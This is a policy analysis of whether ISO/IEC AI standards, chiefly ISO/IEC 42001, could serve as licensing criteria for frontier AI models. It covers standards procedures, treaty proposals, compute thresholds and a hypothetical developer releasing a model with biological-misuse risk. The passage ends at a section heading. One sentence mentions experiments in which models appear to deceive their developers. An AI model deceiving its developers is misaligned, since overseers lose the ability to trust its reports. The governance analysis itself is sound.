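# Existing ISO/IEC AI standards as licensing criteria for frontier AI

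## Standards, certificates and licences

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary standards, and since 2017 they have had a joint committee on artificial intelligence. One of its standards, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and outside bodies certify companies against it. Over the same period, researchers and campaigners have proposed that governments license frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. A developer would need official permission to train or release a given model. States that agreed by treaty to require such licences would have to specify what applicants must show, and the ISO/IEC standards are the obvious international texts to cite. Whether these standards could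 serve as licensing criteria depends first on what kind of documents they are.

### ISO, IEC and their committee on AI

ISO is a non-governmental organisation founded in 1947 and based in Geneva. It brings together experts from more than 170 member countries, according to *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a catalogue page from the standards seller iTeh Standards. IEC does the same work for electrical and electronic technology. Governments as such are not members of either organisation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that each state can nominate one body, private or public, as its member of ISO. The American member, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private association, while the Chinese member is a state agency.

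The AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is subcommittee 42 of the two organisations' joint technical committee on information technology. At a meeting in Vladivostok, the parent committee agreed to create it, and it first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). ANSI runs the secretariat and the chair is American, but in late 2024 the conveners of the five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. Outside organisations can follow the work as liaisons. ISO's list of liaisons includes the European Commission, the OECD, UNESCO, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and industry groups such as MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. The list includes no AI safety institutes (the government bodies that test advanced models), though an institute can contribute through its country's national body.

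SC 42 follows the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' shared rulebook. Under the current edition (ISO/IEC, 2026), each country in a joint committee has one vote, however large its AI industry. A national body, another committee or an outside organisation with full liaison status can propose a new standard. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, commit experts to it. A vote against counts only if it comes with a reason. The experts write a working draft, and the committee comments on successive versions until its chair judges that there is consensus. Every national body then has twelve weeks to vote on that version.

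ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from an important part of the interests concerned, after a process that tries to reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not be unanimous, and sustained opposition is not a veto. The chair must try in good faith to resolve an objection and may then record it and move on.

A single reluctant state can hold up a treaty negotiated by unanimity but not an ISO text, which helps explain why the standard exists. But a country that lost the argument in SC 42 never agreed to be bound by the outcome, because the standard was voluntary at that stage. A treaty that named the standard would turn a text agreed among standards experts into an obligation between states, some of which might want to reopen it.

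### Requirements, guidance and certificates

ISO and IEC draft their documents with a fixed set of verbs, including "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A requirement, as ISO/IEC (2021) define it, conveys "objectively verifiable criteria", and an organisation that departs from any of them cannot claim to conform. A recommendation suggests a course of action as particularly suitable, and an organisation can decide against it and still claim to conform.

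Certification is a written statement by an outside body that an organisation meets a standard's requirements, so an organisation cannot be certified against a standard that contains only guidance. ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* uses this distinction to classify management system standards (MSS). A management system is the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation directs its own work. Type A standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, contain requirements that an auditor can certify against, while Type B standards contain only guidance. ISO does not issue certificates itself; external certification bodies do.

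ISO/IEC 23894 covers AI risk management, which is closer to a licensing authority's main concern than the subject of any other SC 42 standard. It is guidance, however, so nobody can be certified against it. A treaty could still make it compulsory, but someone would first have to decide which of its recommendations become duties and what counts as fulfilling them. That is much of the drafting the treaty's negotiators would have hoped to avoid by using an existing standard.

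Under another ISO/IEC drafting rule relevant to licensing, committees should write requirements in terms of performance wherever possible. In ISO/IEC's example of a table, a design requirement would specify four wooden legs, while a performance requirement would specify tests of strength and stability that the table must pass. Committees should usually require tests of the finished product rather than regulate the manufacturing process, although some goods, such as pressure vessels, also need an inspection of the process. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, is a process standard, which prescribes how an organisation must work but not the result it must reach.

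This is defensible because the same rules forbid vague phrases such as "sufficiently strong", and they bar a committee from specifying a product's reliability when no known test could verify the claim in a reasonable time. SC 42 could hardly publish the sentence "the model shall be safe" without first having a test for it, even if every member wanted to.

The AI catalogue also includes Technical Specifications and Technical Reports. A Technical Specification can contain requirements, but ISO and IEC use it when the subject is still developing or when there is not enough support for a full International Standard. A Technical Report only collects information and cannot contain requirements or recommendations. ISO and IEC state expressly that none of these documents imposes an obligation by itself, but that legislation or a contract can create one by referring to the document. Lawyers use the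 term "incorporation by reference" for giving a standard legal force by naming it in a law or treaty instead of copying its text.

### The main AI standards

The table lists the texts a licensing regime would be most likely to consider. The status column follows ISO's catalogue as of June 2026.

| Document | Year | Type | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 2022 | International Standard, terminology | Defines AI terms and concepts | Current; amendment on generative AI in draft |
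| ISO/IEC 23894 | 2023 | International Standard, guidance | Managing risk from AI | Current |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | International Standard, requirements | Management system for AI | Current, first edition |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | 2025 | International Standard, guidance | Assessing an AI system's impact on people and society | Current |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | 2025 | International Standard, requirements | Rules for bodies that certify against 42001 | Current |
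| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | 2025 | Technical Specification, requirements and guidance | Applying general software-testing standards to AI | Current |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | none yet | Technical Specification | Verification and validation of AI systems | Late draft |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | none yet | Technical Specification | Red teaming (testing by simulated attack) | Early stage |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | none yet | Technical Specification | Quality of generative AI that answers text prompts | Early stage |

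The organisational standards are finished, but most of the testing documents are not. ISO (2023) describes 42001 as a way to manage AI risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications", and as suitable for organisations of any size in any industry. IEC (2023) presents 23894 as guidance that any organisation can adapt to its own context. The only published testing document in the table, released in November 2025 (ISO, 2025), mainly applies an older series on software testing to AI. The red-teaming project, probably the most relevant to frontier models, had barely begun by June 2026. A specification on addressing risks in generative AI was also still in committee, and no title in the catalogue mentioned frontier or general-purpose models. However, titles are a crude guide to contents, and a general text can apply to frontier developers without naming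 them.

### Proposals to license frontier AI

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to obtain a licence before training a model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit of training compute) to evaluate the models and manage their risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, American state laws have required large developers to publish safety policies and report incidents, and one state's law also requires outside audits from 2028. Developers that break these laws may be fined.

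*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) argued that industry self-regulation would not be enough to protect the public from models with dangerous capabilities that might emerge unexpectedly. It proposed processes for setting safety standards, then registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, then enforcement of the standards, with licensing as one possible way to do this. The proposed standards included risk assessment before release and outside scrutiny of the model, so they went well beyond the management of the company.

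In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (July 2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues sketched an international "Advanced AI Governance Organization" that would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, which could include issuing certifications or licences. They credited ISO and IEC with early efforts to set standards but saw "little in the way of implementation support, oversight or certification". That was fair at the time, but ISO/IEC 42001 came out five months later, and ISO/IEC 42006 has since added rules for the certifiers.

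Trager and colleagues, also in 2023, proposed certifying states. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the proposal, an International AI Organisation would check whether each country's regulation met international standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Each country would decide for itself whether to license individual developers. Trager and colleagues looked to ISO as a possible model for the new organisation because ISO standards influence regulation without a treaty, but the new organisation would develop its own standards.

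Later proposals are mostly stricter about who falls under the rules. They usually set a threshold for training compute, which tends to rise with capability and which regulators can measure. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds of 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil), 10^23 (Bilge), 10^24 (Trager and colleagues) and 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI). Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models, and Bilge would prohibit development above 2.5 × 10^25. Cass-Beggs and colleagues define their upper limits by "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk instead of compute, so someone would still have to define those terms.

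Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty with a compute threshold, above which developers would face compulsory audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable, so the system would work much like a licence. Of these three areas, ISO/IEC 42001 covers governance, and ISO/IEC 27001, an older management system standard from a sister committee, covers information security. For audits of the models themselves, the SC 42 catalogue so far has general testing guidance and some drafts.

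Scholefield and colleagues report several answers to the question of who should write the missing standards. The existing bodies could continue to set standards, with technical help from the safety institutes. The institutes could write standards themselves, which Kristina Fort argues would be quicker but would seem somewhat less legitimate. Or a new international organisation could take over, as Trager and colleagues would prefer.

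### Why a treaty drafter would reach for an ISO text

The most obvious advantage of using existing standards is that they are already written. Treaty negotiations are slow and diplomats are not AI engineers. A treaty article can name ISO/IEC 42001 in one line, whereas negotiating an equivalent would take months of argument over technical detail. Governments already cite standards at national level, and Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* describes the practice as widespread because it lets regulators use the expertise of standards bodies without recreating complex specifications.

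ISO and IEC also write standards with such use in mind. Their drafting rules call for content that countries can adopt as a national standard without change, and suggest splitting a long document into parts when regulations refer to some portions of it. iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) records that Slovenia has already adopted 42001 in this way, publishing it in May 2026 as a national version of a European standard. American and Chinese experts both hold offices in SC 42, so someone drafting licensing rules could point to a text that the two leading AI powers helped produce, which is true of few documents on AI safety.

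Trade law gives countries some reason to use ISO and IEC standards. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, and the WTO formally recognises ISO and IEC as international standards bodies. But Roberts and Ziosi point out that the agreement makes broad exceptions where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and countries diverge in practice. The agreement also concerns traded products, so it may have little bearing on permission to train a model that has not yet left the laboratory.

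It is also unclear whether bodies such as ISO and IEC are suited to setting standards for AI. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, including people who write them and people who are supposed to use them. The interviewees respected the international bodies for their procedures and broad representation. They also reported that most AI standards had low adoption, with 42001 a partial exception, and that the bodies had difficulty with value-laden questions and with the speed of the technology. The study looked at bias in language models, and Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that this case represents every area of AI. Still, how much catastrophic risk to accept is at least as value-laden as what counts as fair, and the technology is the same. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and IEC should keep to well-established "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" technical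 specifications to newer, more agile institutions working in partnership with them. A licensing authority for frontier AI would mostly have to decide on leading-edge problems, so on their argument it would need other criteria alongside the ISO standards.

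## What a licensing criterion has to do

A licensing authority has to answer yes or no, and a developer that hears no will want a reason it can contest. A licensing criterion is a condition that an applicant must meet to get the licence, and failure to meet it justifies refusal. Plenty of sound advice cannot do that job. An authority told to license developers that "manage risks responsibly" could refuse almost anyone, or no one. A criterion is substantive, meaning that it can carry the decision by itself, if it passes five tests:

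- It is determinate: two competent inspectors who examine the same applicant reach the same verdict.
- It is discriminating: it separates acceptable cases from unacceptable ones.
- The authority can check it with the access, staff and time it actually has.
- It concerns the thing that the licence permits. A driving test examines the driver, and says nothing about the brakes.
- It is current: it still tracks the danger on the day the authority applies it.

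A criterion can meet some of these requirements and fail others. A rule that applications must be complete is determinate and easy to check, but it doesn't discriminate, because a dangerous developer can fill in forms as well as a careful one. A rule that the model must pose no unacceptable risk would discriminate between safe and dangerous models, but only if inspectors could agree on how to apply it.

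American policy in 2026 shows what a lack of determinate criteria means in practice. An executive order of 2 June let the National Security Agency decide when a system counts as a "covered frontier model" and set up voluntary reviews before release, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, calls what followed a stark contradiction of it. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from two models made by the American developer Anthropic, then lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised a testing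 framework in August but did not publish it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as one of the unknowns of a "de facto" licensing system. Even if the hidden criteria are excellent, developers cannot prepare for them and outsiders, who under a treaty would include other states, cannot check whether officials apply them consistently. A published ISO/IEC text is plainly better in this respect.

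### The organisation, the training run and the model

A licence can attach to an organisation, a training run or a model. American law often regulates banks and insurers as organisations, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for treating large AI developers the same way. Drug approval attaches to a product. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes the US Food and Drug Administration's staged process as a template for AI, because developers would deal with the regulator throughout development and fewer new risks would surface after approval. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) distinguishes a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. Deployment licences have more precedents in other high-risk industries, but someone could steal a model before its release, so the paper treats development licences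 as a possible addition.

The conditions in these proposals often apply to something other than what is being licensed. For a development licence, *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests security against theft, registers of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. The risk assessment can be specific to the run, but the security and the registers belong to the company and would be much the same whatever it was about to train. *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes a framework by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley that would make licences conditional on "maintaining" programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The quoted wording leaves open what should happen if a developer maintains all four and then gets an alarming test result.

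Training compute works well as a criterion for licensing training runs. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* calls it relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining, regulators could roughly predict a run's results from its inputs.

Compute works less well as a criterion for the finished model. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In the same month OpenAI released a preview of its model o1 and the much smaller o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, although it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Such models also do better with more time to compute an answer, which training compute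 does not measure. It is also unclear what the training figure should include. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, or the compute used to repeat work after a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint.

Deciding who needs a licence is different from deciding who gets one, and most compute thresholds do only the first. Exceeding 10^26 FLOP does not by itself make a training run unacceptable, except under the few proposals that ban development above a compute ceiling.

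An evaluation, which tests what a model can or will do, suits a licence for a model. It comes too late for a licence to begin training, although an authority could test the developer's earlier models or require pauses for testing during the run. Some dangers never show up in a model's test results. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the handling of secret algorithms and sabotage by insiders. For such reasons, they want regulation to focus often on a developer's procedures, though they take no position on specific requirements. If a treaty licensed organisations, ISO/IEC 42001 would at least address what was being licensed.

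### Design, performance and management

Long before AI, regulators had to choose between prescribing a process and prescribing a result. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Design rules, which the paper calls technology-based, prescribe a firm's equipment or steps, and performance rules prescribe its results. Management-based rules intervene earlier, at the planning stage, by requiring the firm to analyse its own hazards, write a plan to control them and, usually, carry out the plan.

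Food safety is their clearest example. American meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which does not detect bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that require meat and poultry plants to analyse the hazards at every stage of processing, choose points where those hazards can be controlled, set a limit for each point and keep records. The plant chooses the limits. A developer under a management standard similarly sets its own risk criteria, which it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

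Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for this approach where two conditions hold. Firms differ or their technology keeps changing, so no single design rule suits them all, and the regulator cannot cheaply measure the outcome, or a good proxy for it, as a performance rule would require.

They also model when a firm will plan and follow through without pressure. Planning costs C, and carrying out the plan yields a payoff M, which the firm learns only after planning. Left alone, the firm plans if its expected payoff E(M) exceeds C, and carries out the plan if M is positive. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on firms discovering that M is positive. It requires them to plan but not to act, and in one survey about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. If M is negative, the regulator also has to enforce the plan, with an expected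 penalty larger than the loss from following it. A frontier developer whose plan requires it to shelve a finished model faces a very large negative M. An authority that checked only whether the plan existed would rely on the developer to act against its own commercial interest.

After the new food safety rules came in, Salmonella in sampled meat fell by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product, although Coglianese and Lazer caution that such comparisons do not control for other causes. Yet when the department reviewed 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44 of them, mostly incomplete hazard analyses. Safety seems to have improved even though few of the reviewed plants fully conformed. This is encouraging for management-based regulation, but it suggests that conformity is an uncertain guide to which plants are safe.

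### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is a natural case for management-based regulation because it changes quickly and its uses and harms vary widely. Its uses include driving cars, recommending posts and sorting job applicants. They would accept a performance test for an AI-assisted braking system, which has a single function. A uniform test for a general-purpose model would be harder to devise because people can use the model for almost anything.

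Their case is weaker for frontier licensing than for AI as a whole. The American rule on chemical accidents that Coglianese and Lazer studied covers more than 25,000 facilities, while Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. These developers also copy one another, and nearly all adopted o1's approach after its release. Differences between firms are therefore a poor reason to avoid a common rule, and change in the technology over time is a better one. Coglianese and Lazer count a sector as heterogeneous if its technology is unstable, even if its firms are alike, and frontier AI easily meets that definition.

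Nobody can measure a model's chance of contributing to a catastrophe the way a laboratory tests meat for Salmonella, but proxy tests exist for some dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out a simulated multi-stage attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete the attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The network had no active defences, so the result overstates what the model would achieve against an actively defended network, but a regulator could still base a performance rule on this kind of test. Deception is harder to test for, because researchers dispute whether existing experiments, in which models seem to deceive their developers, predict how models will behave in ordinary use.

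Management-based regulation therefore suits part of the problem, and regulators can combine it with other rules. The Department of Agriculture added limits on E. coli and Salmonella to its planning requirements. Coglianese and Crum also accept targeted prescriptive rules, such as requiring a chatbot to respond in a specified way when a user asks for help with self-harm. Because there are few frontier developers, it is also practical to approve plans in advance, which would be prohibitively expensive with thousands of sites. An agency would still need people able to judge the plans. The department's meat inspectors often lacked that expertise, and officials in the two largest inspection offices estimated that reviewing every plan would take up to five more years.

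### The case against the ISO/IEC standards

The argument against using the ISO/IEC standards as licensing criteria has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The standards govern an organisation's process and do not fix the results it must reach.
2. They set no capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability in a model that trigger set safeguards or a halt.
3. They give no methods for evaluating frontier models.
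4. ISO and IEC revise them too slowly for frontier AI.
5. Therefore, they cannot serve alone as substantive criteria for licensing frontier AI.

Premise 1 does not support the conclusion on its own, because a rule about process can be a good criterion if the process reliably determines the result or if the licence is for the organisation. The argument also needs the claim that a well-managed developer can still produce an unacceptable model, which seems hard to deny.

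Premise 2 is the most important to the argument, because without a threshold the authority cannot tell which models to allow and which to refuse. A defender can reply that developers may set their own thresholds under the standard. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), distinguishes "compliance assurance", which checks whether a developer follows its published safety framework, from "adequacy assurance", which checks whether the framework meets minimum government standards. Under ARI's proposal, developers would express their thresholds as model behaviour or evaluation results, but the government would always judge adequacy itself. An authority that accepted whatever thresholds an applicant chose would be checking only compliance. Current and proposed laws leave the same gap as the ISO/IEC standards, if ARI's *The Path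 for Federal Frontier AI Governance* is right that none of them requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

Premise 3 concerns whether a criterion gives a definite result that can be checked, since inspectors who choose their own tests may reach different verdicts on the same model. This gap is perhaps the easiest to fill, because a treaty could take its test methods from another source.

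Premise 4 fits poorly with premise 1. A text that covers only how to manage risk contains little that can go out of date, whereas *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a threshold drawn at today's frontier will soon cover a far broader range of models, including those of smaller firms. Slow revision does most harm to technical content, which the standards lack according to premises 2 and 3. The objection is stronger as a dilemma. A general text stays current but cannot distinguish between models, and a text specific enough to do so would need revising more often than ISO and IEC may be able to manage.

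The conclusion is only that meeting the standards should not be sufficient for a licence. Showing that the standards are useless would require different evidence, such as evidence that developers who conform are no safer than those who do not. A treaty could make conformity necessary for a licence, alongside other criteria. That choice needs its own defence, because it would let the authority refuse a developer whose model is harmless but whose documents are incomplete. The authority could instead treat conformity as neither necessary nor sufficient, and count it only as evidence that a developer's test reports are reliable.

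### Two developers with the same paperwork

Suppose two developers apply for licences with identical paperwork. They have listed the same hazards and held the same reviews, and an auditor finds no fault with either. Their new models have the same worrying test results, but one developer would release its model and the other would withhold it.

Something like this happened in 2026. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. AISI then found that GPT-5.5, which was generally available, was comparable at finding security vulnerabilities (Schneier, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*). The parallel is loose because AISI got stronger results from a newer version of Mythos Preview, and the companies' safeguards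 and paperwork may have differed.

If the licence is for the organisation, the two imaginary developers should get the same verdict, since they are equally well run. If it is for releasing the model, the documents do not show whether release is acceptable. The cautious developer's decision does not prove that release would be unacceptable, because an authority with only the documents could not tell whether that developer was too cautious or the other was reckless.

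A management standard can constrain releases to some extent, because an auditor could catch a developer that breaks its own risk criteria. Two developers with the same precise written criteria and the same test results should make the same decision. If they don't, one of them has broken its own rules. But if one developer writes strict criteria and the other writes lax ones, and each follows its own, the auditor has no breach to report. The lax developer's release conforms as fully as the strict developer's decision to withhold, so the authority would need a threshold of its own to refuse the lax developer.

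## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and what it leaves to the developer

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the risk criteria to the developer, but it also imposes duties that a careless developer would find difficult to meet. India has adopted the standard without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for changing a risk or keeping it at its present level, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. Two further annexes contain background material.

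### Scope and risk criteria

Clause 4.3 lets the organisation set the boundaries of its management system, which it must document. In setting them, it must consider its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties, meaning anyone who can affect its decisions or be affected by them. A developer could apply the system to its customer products and leave out the research group that trains new models. The definitions allow for this by stating that where the system covers only part of a company, "top management" means the people who run that part. An authority would therefore have to read the scope statement to know what a claim of conformity covered.

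Boundaries are especially hard to draw for frontier models, because other companies adapt them and build them into their own products. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds little guidance on how to draw them in practice, which leaves blind spots where one company's system meets another's.

The most important passage for licensing is in clause 6.1.1, which requires the organisation to establish and maintain risk criteria that support "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks". The clause contains no numbers, no list of harms and no minimum level of safety. According to a note, the organisation's role is to adopt "a vision of risk adapted to its context".

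In older industries, regulators write the criteria for acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A developer under ISO/IEC 42001 could write a criterion as exact as these, but an auditor would also have little ground to object if the developer wrote that a risk is acceptable when management expects the benefits to outweigh it.

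ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limits on an organisation's products or services because the ISO/IEC rules, in their 2021 edition, forbid a management system standard from including test methods or "performance levels (i.e. setting of limits)" for them. Under this rule, SC 42 could not add a limit on dangerous biological knowledge to the next edition of 42001 and would have to put it in a different kind of document.

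### Assessing and accepting risks

Clause 6.1.2 requires a process for assessing risks. The organisation must identify risks that help or hinder its AI objectives, assess the potential consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, and compare the results with its risk criteria. It must also assess how likely each risk is, though only "where applicable". The organisation chooses its own objectives. Annex C suggests eleven, including safety, fairness, privacy and maintainability, but none is compulsory.

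This clause limits the developer's discretion somewhat by requiring it to design the process so that repeated assessments "can produce consistent, valid and comparable results". A developer that rated biological risk on one scale in March and switched to another in June because the first had produced an unwelcome result would struggle to meet this requirement.

ISO/IEC 42001 addresses misuse indirectly, through an impact assessment. Clause 6.1.4 requires this assessment to cover "foreseeable misuse" and the consequences for societies as well as individuals, and the organisation must consider the results in its risk assessment. Without this requirement, a developer could overlook the danger of a chatbot helping someone make a pathogen, because that is not an intended use, and under clause 6.1.1 the organisation determines its risks according to the system's domain, intended use and context.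 But the organisation designs the impact assessment, decides which outsiders may see the results and, in practice, decides what is foreseeable. Ziosi and colleagues describe frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier models, whose abilities depend on the prompts and tools people give them.

Clause 6.1.3 requires the developer to choose how to treat the risks it has assessed and to write a treatment plan. "Designated management" must approve the plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the developer has applied its safeguards. The clause does not specify how senior these managers must be or require them to be independent of the product, so in a small company the approver could be the founder who promised investors the release. It also sets no limit on the residual risk that managers may accept.

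### Monitoring, audits and correction

The organisation has almost complete freedom over measurement. Under clause 9.1, it determines what to monitor, when and by which methods, and the methods must "ensure valid results" only "as applicable". In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, written for privacy professionals, Davies notes this freedom and calls the standard "light on detail". Davies thinks this suits companies already developing their own frameworks, but not those looking for a complete template. A licensing authority would have a further problem, since two developers could send it monitoring reports about entirely different things.

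Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at intervals the organisation plans. The auditors check whether the management system meets the standard's requirements and the organisation's own, and whether staff apply it effectively. They can be employees, but the organisation must select them to ensure objectivity and impartiality. Under clause 9.3, top management then reviews the system using audit results, monitoring trends and earlier decisions, and records what it decides to change. Neither clause requires the organisation to send anything to an outside body.

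Clause 10.2 covers nonconformities, which are failures to fulfil a requirement. The organisation must correct the failure and deal with its consequences. It must also look for the cause and for similar failures elsewhere, and then review whether the remedy worked. It decides what remedy is "appropriate to the effects". Because the duty applies only when a requirement has been broken, a disaster that followed from a properly accepted risk would not trigger it. Clause 8.1 partly fills this gap by requiring the organisation to monitor whether its controls work and to consider corrective action if they don't.

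### The 38 controls

After an organisation chooses its controls, it must compare them with those in Annex A to check that it has not omitted any necessary ones. The annex arranges its controls in nine groups.

| Group | Controls | What the organisation does | Bearing on severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Writes an AI policy, aligns it with other policies and reviews it | Indirect |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Assigns responsibilities and sets up a way to report concerns | Considerable: staff can report a danger |
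| Resources | 5 | Documents data, tools, computing and staff skills | Slight |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assesses effects on individuals and societies and keeps the results | Strong |
| System life cycle | 9 | Specifies, tests, deploys, monitors and logs the system | Strong: includes conditions for release |
| Data | 5 | Manages the source, quality and preparation of data | Some, if it filters hazardous training material |
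| Information for others | 4 | Informs users, receives reports of harm and plans how to communicate incidents | Some, mainly after release |
| Use of AI | 3 | Sets objectives and processes for responsible use | Slight for a developer's release decision |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divides responsibilities along the supply chain | Some, if others adapt the model |

Annex A states that not all of its controls "are required to be used", and organisations can design their own. Each organisation records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies every inclusion and exclusion. It can exclude a control because its own risk assessment did not find it necessary. A developer that wrongly rates biological misuse as negligible can therefore justify excluding the controls that might have exposed the mistake. Clause 6.1.4 still requires an impact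 assessment, whichever controls the developer excludes.

Two life-cycle controls come closest to a safety test for release. One requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate the system, and the other requires it to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". The organisation decides which requirements are appropriate. If the system fails to meet the documented criteria, the guidance in Annex B is to reconsider or manage the shortcomings of its intended use, "its performance requirements" and the way the organisation addresses the impacts. On a natural reading, relaxing the performance requirements is one of the options. The statement of applicability doesn't have to include a justification for departing from this guidance.

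The guidance on reporting concerns is more demanding. It calls for confidential or anonymous channels, qualified staff with powers to investigate, and protection from reprisals. A frontier developer that adopted it all would give its employees a real way to report concerns.

Most of the technical examples in Annex B concern systems with a defined task. They include acceptable error rates, poor image resolution and the F1 score, which measures how well a classifier avoids both false alarms and misses. This fits Ziosi and colleagues' judgement that 42001 and its risk management companion, ISO/IEC 23894, mainly address narrow AI. The annex lists model theft, an important concern for frontier developers, among the security threats to identify, but the standard does not mention weapons, red teaming or dangerous capabilities.

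### A model that gives dangerous biological help

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has trained a new general-purpose model. Its testers find that the model can guide a person with little training through several difficult steps in producing a dangerous virus. Larkfield adds a filter to block such conversations, but the testers still get past it in about one attempt in fifty.

Larkfield has put the whole company within the scope of its management system. Its impact assessment lists making a biological weapon as a foreseeable misuse that could cause mass deaths. Its risk assessment puts the severity at the top of the scale and the likelihood near the bottom. The treatment plan is to use the filter, monitor for suspicious accounts and keep the option of restricting the model to vetted laboratories. So far the standard has shaped much of what Larkfield does.

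Larkfield then compares the risk with its criteria. Suppose these make a risk unacceptable only if the model would add materially to the help people can already get from rival models. Two rivals offer similar help, so Larkfield concludes that its release would make little difference. The product director accepts the residual risk, and the model goes on sale. The company counts blocked conversations every month, internal auditors find the records complete, and top management reviews them, so the release conforms to ISO/IEC 42001.

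Such criteria are realistic. Ziosi and colleagues report that many frontier developers increasingly rely on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds compared with a baseline, and that their baselines vary and include competitors' models. If every developer compares its model with competitors' models, the total risk can rise without any developer's assessment showing it.

Now suppose Larkfield's criteria had instead made a risk unacceptable if the model, with its safeguards, gives an untrained person substantial help towards a weapon of mass casualties, whatever else is on the market. With the same model, filter and test results, Larkfield judges that one success in fifty attempts is too many and withholds the model. This decision also conforms to the standard.

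Larkfield could still fall short of the standard in several ways:

- It has no risk criteria, or its criteria are too vague to separate acceptable from unacceptable risks (6.1.1).
- Its impact assessment omits biological misuse after its own testers have shown that the model can help with it (6.1.4).
- The designated managers have not accepted the residual risk (6.1.3).
- It never checks whether the filter works, or it learns that users are getting past it and does not review the treatment plan (8.3).
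- Its auditors report one of these failures and nobody acts on the report (10.2).

The outcome is less clear if Larkfield releases the model in breach of its own risk criteria. No clause expressly forbids managers from accepting a risk that the criteria class as unacceptable, but an auditor would probably record a nonconformity if Larkfield's written release process made the criteria binding. Larkfield could, however, loosen the criteria beforehand, because clause 6.3 requires only that it make changes to the management system "in a planned manner". An auditor might ask how looser criteria fit the duty of continual improvement in clause 10.1, and Larkfield could answer that the new criteria suit its business better.

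### The argument from process orientation

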